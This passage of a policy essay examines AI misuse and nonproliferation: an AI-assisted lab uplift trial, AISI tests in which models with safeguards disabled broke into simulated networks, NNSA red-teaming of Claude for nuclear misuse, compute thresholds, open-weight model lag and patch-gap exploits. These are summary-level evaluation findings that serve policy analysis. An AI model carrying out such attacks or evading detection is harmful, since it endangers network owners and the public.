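The AI group did better on some other measures. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated a 1.4-fold uplift on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered participants, to 2.62.

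So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete them. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The result is good evidence against a dramatic effect of the 2025 models on novices, but it does little to rule out a smaller one.

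The trial also supports the tacit-knowledge argument less than its headline figure suggests. Growing cells requires clean technique and a trained eye, and specialists had expected novices to struggle without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, so video demonstrations may have replaced some of the teaching. The AI group had particular trouble assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Better models could correct these errors of information without any improvement in users' manual skill.

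Other features of the trial made it easier than a real attack. The organisers supplied the laboratory and an inventory of materials and split the work into separate tasks, so participants never had to set up a laboratory or carry one project through from start to finish. Real attackers would have to do both, probably in secret.

People with scientific training may also be a greater concern than novices. The novices could not always recognise a bad answer or think of the right follow-up question, and those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Trained researchers can check a model's answers, and Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which AI sped up such researchers' work. Someone with a biology degree and a partly working method might gain more than any of the novices. The models of late 2026 are also more than a year newer, so 2.62 is not necessarily a ceiling for them.

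### Cyberattacks, where AI can do the work itself

AI models can carry out cyberattacks themselves by typing commands, whereas they can't physically do lab work. In hacking, AI can therefore fully make up for an attacker's lack of skill. The strongest recent evidence of dangerous capability also comes from hacking.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company for the first time. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the hardest one, a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months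 working on this range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168; the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin reports that the successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. The older literature describes similar troubleshooting as something only an experienced practitioner could do.

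The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes. The lack of defenders matters because the models seem relatively weak at avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, put that model's average success at 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, although it later beat AISI's range, so the two evaluators evidently mean different things by "hardened".

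AISI measured the model's capability, but the uplift depends on who is using the model and what they could have done without it. An intelligence agency with expert hackers would gain mainly speed and lower costs, while a criminal who could never have entered such a network would gain the ability to do so. But the criminal would have to defeat the safeguards on the public version or find a model without them. Open-weight models offer one way around those safeguards, though they trail the best closed models by some months.

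Evidence from real attacks arrived in the autumn. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that as late as September, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which dates the rise in attacks to September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC found that attackers were using software frameworks that let AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses, paired with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Security testers had built the frameworks to probe their clients' defences. The agents exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked.

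The NCSC nonetheless called the result "an uplift in capability". The agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run in large numbers. They could find in minutes an exposed password that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks, so an organisation that had already fixed its known weaknesses faced much less extra danger than one that had been relying on attackers not finding them.

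The NCSC's account includes no count of attacks and is based on what victims noticed and reported, so it would miss any quieter attacks already under way. The agents are noisy and therefore easy to notice, but the agency warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

### How specialists test models for nuclear misuse

Nuclear specialists were slower to worry about AI. Bajema (2024), in *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation*, recalls that many in the field expected a digital technology to have little effect on the physical work of a weapons programme. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI had outside experts test it with questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They found that it could shorten a proliferator's research by supplying public information that is hard to find, but that its answers were often vague or wrong and that access to it was not enough to make a weapon.

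An AI company has difficulty judging alone whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, because much of the information needed to do so is secret. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has staff who know this information. In 2024 it began red-teaming Claude models for Anthropic, which means that specialists pose as malicious users and try to get harmful help from the models. The detailed findings are not public, so outsiders cannot say how much the models would have helped malicious actors, or which actors they would have helped.

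The partnership also produced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic reported in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, and the company used it on real conversations with Claude.

A classifier with 96% accuracy can still raise many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of every million nuclear conversations are worrying and that the classifier errs 4% of the time on both worrying and harmless ones. It would flag 96 of the worrying conversations and about 40,000 harmless ones. The real false alarm rate may be much lower, but alarms would still need another check before anyone acted on them. A classifier on one company's service also doesn't cover models that people run on their own computers.

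### A model of secret nuclear programmes

A government has money, laboratories, trained staff and years to work, all of which a lone attacker lacks. AI might help it design a weapon, plan the production of nuclear material and manufacture parts that export controls would otherwise deny it. AI might also help other states detect the weapons program. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this contest between proliferation and detection.

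They give one score, P, to the technologies that help a secret programme, such as AI, 3D printing and design software. Another score, D, covers the technologies that help to detect it, such as satellites, environmental sampling and software that searches trade records. The difference is their Relative Advantage Index:

RAI = P − D

A positive index means that the state hiding a programme has the advantage. Allison and Herzog set P at 20 and D at 50 for 2025, so the index starts at −30. The scores have no units and reflect the common view that detectors are well ahead today.

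P then rises along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly as it nears 120. It has a ceiling because better designs do not remove the need for material and machinery. The formula is P = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt)), where t is the number of years and g is the growth rate. D rises in jumps because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis. In the ordinary case, it gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 more in year 7.

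Another formula converts the index into the chance that others detect a programme: 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI)). The chance is 98% when detectors lead by 10 points, 55% when the sides are level and 12% when the hiding state leads by 10. It never falls below 10%, because others will discover some programmes by luck or through a mistake.

Allison and Herzog assume a 5% chance each year that some state starts a secret attempt, based on a 0.5% chance for each of about ten technically advanced states. As a check, they count four secret programmes uncovered between 1991 and 2024, two of which had begun before 1991. The expected number of undetected attempts over ten years is the yearly attempt rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, summed over those years.

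For example, in the slowest scenario, Limited AI, g = 0.23, so the enabling technologies double about every three years at first, and P overtakes D after 6.3 years. For the remaining 3.7 years, a secret programme has close to a 90% chance of escaping notice, so the expected number of undetected attempts is roughly 3.7 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.17. The doubling time is 25 months in the Disruptive AI scenario and seven months in the Transformative AI scenario.

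Each scenario has a second version in which governments invest early and heavily in detection, a "moonshot" that adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. Allison and Herzog then repeat the calculations on the assumption that a large lead for the hiding side tempts more states to try, raising the attempt rate to as much as four times its starting level. The expected numbers of undetected attempts in ten years are:

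| Pace of AI | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Moonshot, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

If the expected number of undetected attempts is 1.44, the chance of at least one is 76%. Heavy investment in detection almost removes the risk when AI progresses slowly, but reduces it much less when AI progresses fast, because P overtakes D before most of the detection upgrades arrive.

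Allison and Herzog present the model as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast, and several of its results follow directly from the chosen numbers. At the starting gap of −30, the formula gives a detection chance above 99.99%, which is far higher than the 90% they cite as the IAEA's target and hard to reconcile with inspectors' failure to notice Iraq's programme. P can climb to 120, while D stops at 82 even with the moonshot, so the hiding side must eventually get ahead unless governments keep improving detection. The most encouraging result, Limited AI with the moonshot, doesn't show this because the model stops at year 10, when detectors are still 2 points ahead. On the same equations, they lose their lead about four months later.

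The growth rates are the part of the model least supported by evidence. The seven-month doubling time comes from AI's progress on some measured tasks, but the model treats it as the rate at which hiding a nuclear programme gets easier. The laboratory trial casts doubt on that step, because models that beat specialists on written tests gave novices only modest help in the laboratory. Allison and Herzog cite a related objection from Montgomery, who argues that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes. They answer that general-purpose AI is different because ordinary commercial use will already have trained people to work with it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations. This answer is plausible for design and planning but less convincing for producing nuclear material, which still takes large amounts of equipment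 and time.

If AI advances at the fastest rate, Allison and Herzog recommend restricting the technology, through export controls and limits on model weights, and giving states fewer reasons to want the bomb. In their model, with ordinary detection and more states tempted, slowing from the Transformative to the Disruptive pace cuts the expected number of undetected attempts from 1.44 to 0.36. But the model assumes a pace for AI progress, so it cannot show whether any control would slow AI that much.

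## What to control, and how long control can last

A government that wants to slow the spread of dangerous AI capabilities must choose what to restrict. Nuclear negotiators had an obvious choice, since nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. AI has nothing as good to restrict. Advanced chips come closest, but developers learn to do more with fewer of them every year, so a limit that works today will miss dangerous models later. Controls on AI therefore mostly delay dangerous capabilities, and their value depends on how long the delay lasts and how people use it.

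### What makes a good controlled item

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium, together called fissile material, suit a control regime for several reasons. They are necessary for a bomb. The young physicists who designed a credible one at Livermore in the 1960s could not have built it without fissile material. They are scarce, because few states own the plants that make them. They are physical, so a state that gives some away has less left. They also emit radiation that detectors can pick up at close range.

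Finally, inspectors can account for fissile materials by comparing the amount that enters a plant with the total that leaves, remains in storage or is used up. A reactor consumes uranium-235 and produces plutonium at rates that physicists can calculate from its operating history. If the amounts do not match, someone has made a measurement error, lost material in the pipes or diverted it.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 given earlier are significant quantities, and they allow for losses during manufacture. For uranium that still needs enriching, the significant quantity is larger, at 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium or 10 tonnes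 of natural uranium. Those 10 tonnes contain about 71 kilograms of uranium-235, but an enrichment plant would leave some of it in the waste.

The IAEA plans its inspections around the loss of one "significant quantity", its official figure for how much nuclear material could be enough for a bomb. Critics say an eighth of that could be enough. Even if they are right, the amount a bomb needs depends mainly on physics, so the IAEA has been able to keep the same figures for decades.

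### Chips, weights, data, algorithms and people

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments track AI chips much as they track fissile material, and protect model weights as they protect other sensitive information. The table applies the nuclear criteria to chips, weights and the other main inputs to AI.

| Input | Necessary? | Scarce? | Countable? | Detectable from outside? |
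|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes | Yes | Yes, by weight | At close range, by its radiation |
| AI chips | Yes, but fewer each year | Yes, with few manufacturers | Yes | Only in large data centres |
| Model weights | Yes, to run a model | Only until someone publishes or steals them | No, because copies are free | No |
| Training data | Yes | Mostly not | No | No |
| Algorithms | Yes | Only while secret | No | No |
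| Skilled people | Yes, for now | Yes | Roughly | Partly, through jobs and contacts |

Chips are the best candidate for control because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory onwards or, in the worst case, halt production.

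Governments could also start from existing data on who holds AI computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

However, chips give off no radiation, so an inspector with a detector cannot find a hidden store of them, and smuggling adds to the number that nobody can locate. Satellites can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment, but a small one looks like any other commercial building. Chips also aren't used up by training, so a company can train a prohibited model on them for three months and then return them to lawful work, and a count before and after would find every chip in place. The world's stock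 is also growing fast. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the computing capacity added each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

Model weights fail most of the criteria. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Before publication, the developer may keep only a few copies in a few places, so security can protect them. After a single leak or a deliberate release, nobody can recall the copies.

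Most data is too widely available to control, since much of it comes from the public web. A government could still protect particular collections, such as laboratory records about dangerous viruses. This would limit the information a model has about one subject but not its general ability.

Algorithms, the methods that developers use to build and train models, are hard to control. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations required less computing capacity than eight of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips provide, which is far too little for inspectors to find. Some important innovations only prove useful in large models, though, and researchers need far more chips to test those. A government could also ban publication of research on algorithms,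 but this would hinder scientists who work on harmless or beneficial projects.

Skilled people are a more promising target for control. Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people can advance leading AI research, few enough for an inspectorate to interview many of them. But AI systems already do some of the research, and Scher expects them to do much more. Unlike people, these systems can be copied by anyone who has their weights. If they take over most of the work, controlling human experts will stop being useful.

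Hatz reviews critics of the nuclear analogy, who object that AI is digital and hard to detect. This is true of weights, data and algorithms, but only partly true of chips. So most proposals for international agreements begin with chips, even though an inspector can learn much less from a chip than from a kilogram of plutonium.

### Compute thresholds as significant quantities

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. For example, a law might require developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Inspectors can use the threshold to judge how much use of chips matters, roughly as they use the significant quantity for plutonium.

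An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of this in practice. At that rate, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Analysts often measure the computing capacity of other chips in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100.

There is no agreed threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft international agreements that each propose one. The strictest would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, another above 10²⁵, and the other two above 10²⁷, a thousand times the strictest limit. By contrast, the IAEA's critics dispute its figures by at most a factor of eight.

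The strictest draft also sets a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model, because someone who downloads an open-weight model benefits from all the computing power used to train it and may need relatively little more to adapt it. A state that bought uranium already enriched to near weapons grade would have a similar head start.

A compute threshold is also an indirect measure of what a model can do. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a large part of a bomb, whereas 10²⁶ operations can produce a brilliant model or a mediocre one. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many capability tests. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4 on it, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2, a difference too small to mean much. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and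 Kimi K2.5 about 5.8 × 10²⁴, which is 86 times less. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but a threshold of 10²⁶ would probably have covered Grok 4 and missed Kimi K2.5.

### Why the threshold has to keep falling

Developers continually find ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C operations today, it will take C ÷ 6ᵗ operations after t years. For a model that first took 10²⁶ operations, the calculation gives:

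| Years later | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would cover the first developer to reach this capability but miss everyone who reached it a year later. At the same rate, the compute required would fall in about fourteen months by a factor of eight, the full factor in dispute between the IAEA and its critics.

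The change also makes inspection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can usually find data centres with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, provided nobody is hiding them. At around 1,000 H100-equivalents, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. On the figures above, a developer would go from the larger size to the smaller in less than two years. Better chips add to the problem by fitting the same computing power into a smaller building.

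The sixfold figure is an average and may not continue. It also describes what a developer could do with the best current methods, which some companies keep secret. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the same capability would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. Even then, a regulator would have to cut the threshold roughly tenfold every two years to keep covering that capability.

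There is evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is already too high. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of the computing power used had typically been too high. AI companies usually keep these figures secret from competitors, so regulators had been setting thresholds without knowing how much computing power the leading models used.

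IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the policy argument of Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish. When Anthropic backed SB 53, a Californian AI law, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. The recommendation is more credible because it appears to go against Anthropic's interest. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

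Each cut to the threshold brings more developers under the regime, many of them harmless, which makes the regime more expensive and less popular. The IAEA would face a comparable problem if a bomb required grams of plutonium instead of kilograms, because it would have to inspect many more laboratories and measure plutonium much more precisely.

Anthropic's disclosure alarmed some supporters of international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong, pointed to Plan A, a proposal that developers publish their algorithmic advances. The plan assumes that inspectors will monitor every cluster of chips large enough to exploit those advances. If leading models need much less computing power than outsiders thought, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers "most" Claude models, so the strongest could still have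 used more than 10²⁶. This matters because a threshold only has to cover the capabilities that governments fear. If those appear only in the very largest models, a threshold of 10²⁶ may remain useful for some time.

Another approach is to measure the model instead of the computing power used to train it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Lower loss generally means a stronger model. A company that found a more efficient training method would reach the limit sooner, so better methods would not weaken a limit on loss the way they weaken a compute threshold.

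Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. Loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a model could gain dangerous skills without any change in its loss. An inspector would also need the developer's cooperation to measure loss, so it could help companies that already want to slow down together but would not help anyone find a secret project.

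### How far behind open-weight models are

Most people who obtain a powerful model will download it rather than train it. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models is therefore a practical measure of how long a capability stays under its developer's control.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. The lag therefore depends on the date of measurement. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open model. Three earlier flagship releases were between 71 and 130 days behind when they came out. Companies may have had equally good models in private before then, so the lag since the capability first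 existed is probably longer.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete. The best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so open models lag by 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, found that the task length for open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but later measurements show little sign that the gap is closing.

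The lag is more worrying for offensive cyber skills, and several organisations have measured it separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that an open-weight model released in November matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

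| What was compared | Date of the measurement | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cyber skills (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Cyber skills (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber skills (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
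| Simulated networks (AISI) | December 2026 | About 5 months |

The tests in the table differ too much to show a precise trend, but AISI judged in December that the gap had broadly held since July. Open models seem to lag further on cyber skills than on general ability. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, reached a similar conclusion without estimating the lag in time. It found GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open model on cyber when it came out, significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The two institutes later jointly tested Kimi K3, which had succeeded GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 also trailed by a wide margin, although its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

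Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed models, they become more dangerous because the closed models keep improving. An open model five months behind in 2026 can do far more damage than one that was eight months behind in 2025.

The cost of using a capability is also falling. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than that average, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. AISI compared the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier, on cyber tasks that both always solved. At advertised prices, DeepSeek cost $0.28 a task and Claude cost $12.50, so the price of one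 attempt with Claude would cover about 45 with DeepSeek.

Open-weight releases currently seem to limit how long control can last more than efficiency gains do. A group that runs 1,000 H100s for 100 days can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the group could train its own version of a 10²⁶-operation model after nearly two years. It could download an open-weight model of similar ability after perhaps three to seven months. For such a group, a well-funded developer's decision to publish its weights matters much more than the group's own progress. A government that restricted only chips would not stop the group from downloading the model.

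### Using the months gained

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls this delay an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The buffer runs from when a capability first appears in the most advanced models to when it becomes widely available. Toner doubts that governments can or should keep such capabilities scarce permanently, and wants society to use the buffer to prepare. A government that accepts this view would judge a control by how long it delays wide availability and how much safer people are when the delay ends.

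A developer can extend the buffer for defenders by restricting a model's release. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public and gave it to selected companies and maintainers of important software so they could find and repair flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became available about seven months later, so the restriction didn't prevent comparable skills from spreading, but it gave some defenders a head start. It also let a private company decide which defenders would have that advantage.

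The most direct use of the time is to repair software, but publishing a repair lets attackers compare the new code with the old, work out what was wrong, and attack users who have not yet updated. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this on Firefox. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

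This weakens the case for relying on the buffer. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber skills, yet it could still exploit a flaw that defenders had just found, because the fix revealed where the flaw was. Software makers would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would help more than a longer lag between open and closed models.

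The speed of repair also determines how much each extra month is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders fix 15% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. Then 52% are still vulnerable after four months (0.85⁴) and 32% after seven. If defenders fix 30% a month instead, only 24% are still vulnerable after four months. In this example, doubling the rate of repair leaves fewer systems vulnerable than extending the buffer by three months.

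Real defenders differ widely in how fast they can move. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* observes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. In October 2026, so many serious flaws came to light at once that some people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cites reports of strained emergency responders and takes the strain as a sign that the system is working. That is partly right, since flaws have to come to light before anyone can fix them. But responders who are already at their limit cannot work faster when a new model gives them more flaws to fix.

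A buffer of a few months also helps more with some dangers than with others. A software company can write and distribute a fix in days. Within several months, a company that sells custom-made DNA could probably start screening its orders for known pathogens, a measure that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model for AI companies. Developing a new vaccine or replacing a power grid's control systems can take years, so six months' warning would cover only the beginning of the work.

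Governments could try to lengthen the buffer by restricting open-weight models, but they would lose the benefits of those models. Hospitals and companies can run an open model without sending private data to its developer, and safety researchers can examine its weights. Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

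So far the United States has not taken this course. According to Mozilla, the government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it does not cover open ones. The omission is odd, because the buffer usually ends when open weights are released, and no later review can undo a release. But an American ban would have had little effect on the lag. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A ban would have removed Ergo, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that was 93 days behind, would still have been available to everyone.

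## The routes to an advanced AI capability

A government that closes one route to a powerful AI model usually leaves others open. If it kept every chip from reaching a rival, for example, the rival could still steal the weights of a trained model. Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem, because a state can obtain material for a bomb through many combinations of declared plants, foreign purchases and secret work. They use acquisition path analysis to deal with it. An acquisition path is a sequence of steps an actor could take to obtain a controlled capability, and analysts list every plausible path before deciding which steps to watch.

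*Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (2014) describes how a "state evaluation group" at the IAEA analyzes the acquisition paths for each country. Groups may judge similar countries differently, so the agency built a program called Pathfinder to make their work more consistent. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) explains that a group uses the program to set a detection target for each step on a path. The program then gives the minimum frequency and intensity of inspections that would meet those targets.

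### Measuring a path to the bomb

*Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* (Listner, Canty and colleagues) describes a fully mathematical version of the analysis. It starts with a network in which each node is a form of nuclear material, such as natural uranium or spent fuel, and each edge (a line joining two nodes) is a process that turns one form into another. A state can divert material from a declared facility, misuse a declared facility, import material secretly, or process it in a hidden plant. The analyst deletes the edges a particular state could not use. For example, a state without an enrichment plant cannot misuse one, but it might build one in secret, so the hidden-plant edges stay in every state's network.

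Experts then grade each edge for technical difficulty, time and cost, from 0 for a step that is very attractive to the state to 3 for a very unattractive one. These grades do not yet account for inspectors. The average of the three grades is the edge's weight. Software finds every path through the network to weapons-usable material and adds up the weights along each path to get its length. The analyst keeps the long paths as well as the short ones, because a state may prefer a long path that nobody is watching.

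A path's value to the state, written d, is the length of the shortest path divided by the path's own length. The shortest path has a value of 1, and a path twice as long has a value of 0.5.

The inspectors enter the calculation through the non-detection probability, β, which is the chance that a violation raises no alarm. Each edge has its own β, and the analyst multiplies them to get the β for the whole path. A state that goes unnoticed gains d, and a state that inspectors catch loses a penalty, b. Its average payoff from a path is therefore:

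payoff = d × β − b × (1 − β)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has two paths and that b = 1. It could divert spent fuel (weight 1) and extract the plutonium in its declared reprocessing plant (weight 1). Or it could secretly import uranium hexafluoride gas (weight 1) and enrich it in a hidden plant (weight 3).

| Path | Length | d | β | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel and a declared plant | 2 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 1 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.2 |
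| Imported gas and a hidden plant | 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.89 ≈ 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = +0.2 |

If inspectors never raise false alarms, a state that keeps the rules gets a payoff of 0. The easier path has a negative payoff and the harder one, building a hidden plant, has a positive payoff, so the state builds the plant. Iraq made much the same choice before 1991.

A state no longer gains by cheating on a path once the chance of detection exceeds d ÷ (b + d), which is 50% for the declared plant and 33% for the hidden one. The inspectors in the example have a 60% chance of detecting cheating at the declared plant and a 20% chance at the hidden one. If they can shift effort so that each percentage point given up on one path adds one on the other, they have 80 points to divide and need just over 83, so they cannot quite deter both. Raising the penalty from 1 to 1.2 lowers the thresholds to about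 46% and 30%, which the inspectors can meet. False alarms weaken deterrence, because a state that expects to be accused anyway gains less by keeping the rules.

Listner and colleagues treat the choice as a game in which the state picks a path or complies, and the inspectorate picks a combination of checks. The inspectorate ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as compliance without an alarm, a false alarm, a detected violation and an undetected violation. A computer program searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Sometimes the inspectorate does best by choosing its checks partly at random, so that the state cannot plan around them. The analyst can then look for the cheapest set of checks that still makes compliance the state's best choice. The method includes the attacker's response to the defence, which Cox found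 missing from the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence.

### Seven routes to a powerful model

This arithmetic isn't specific to uranium. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2014 exercise that applied the method to warheads. An imaginary treaty limited two nuclear-armed states to 500 deployed warheads each. Participants looked for ways to cheat, using nodes that represented a weapon's status instead of a material's form. On one path, a state raised its deployed total to 660 by loading reserve warheads onto reserve aircraft. The treaty allowed the state to keep both the warheads and the aircraft in reserve, so it broke the treaty only by combining them.

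AI presents the same difficulty, since a company can lawfully own chips and hold a model that together give it a dangerous capability. The map below is an illustration and does not come from a published study. The closest published work, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), covers checks on hidden computer clusters and on training that a developer spreads over many small clusters.

| Route | What else the actor needs | Nearest nuclear process | Who might notice |
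|---|---|---|---|
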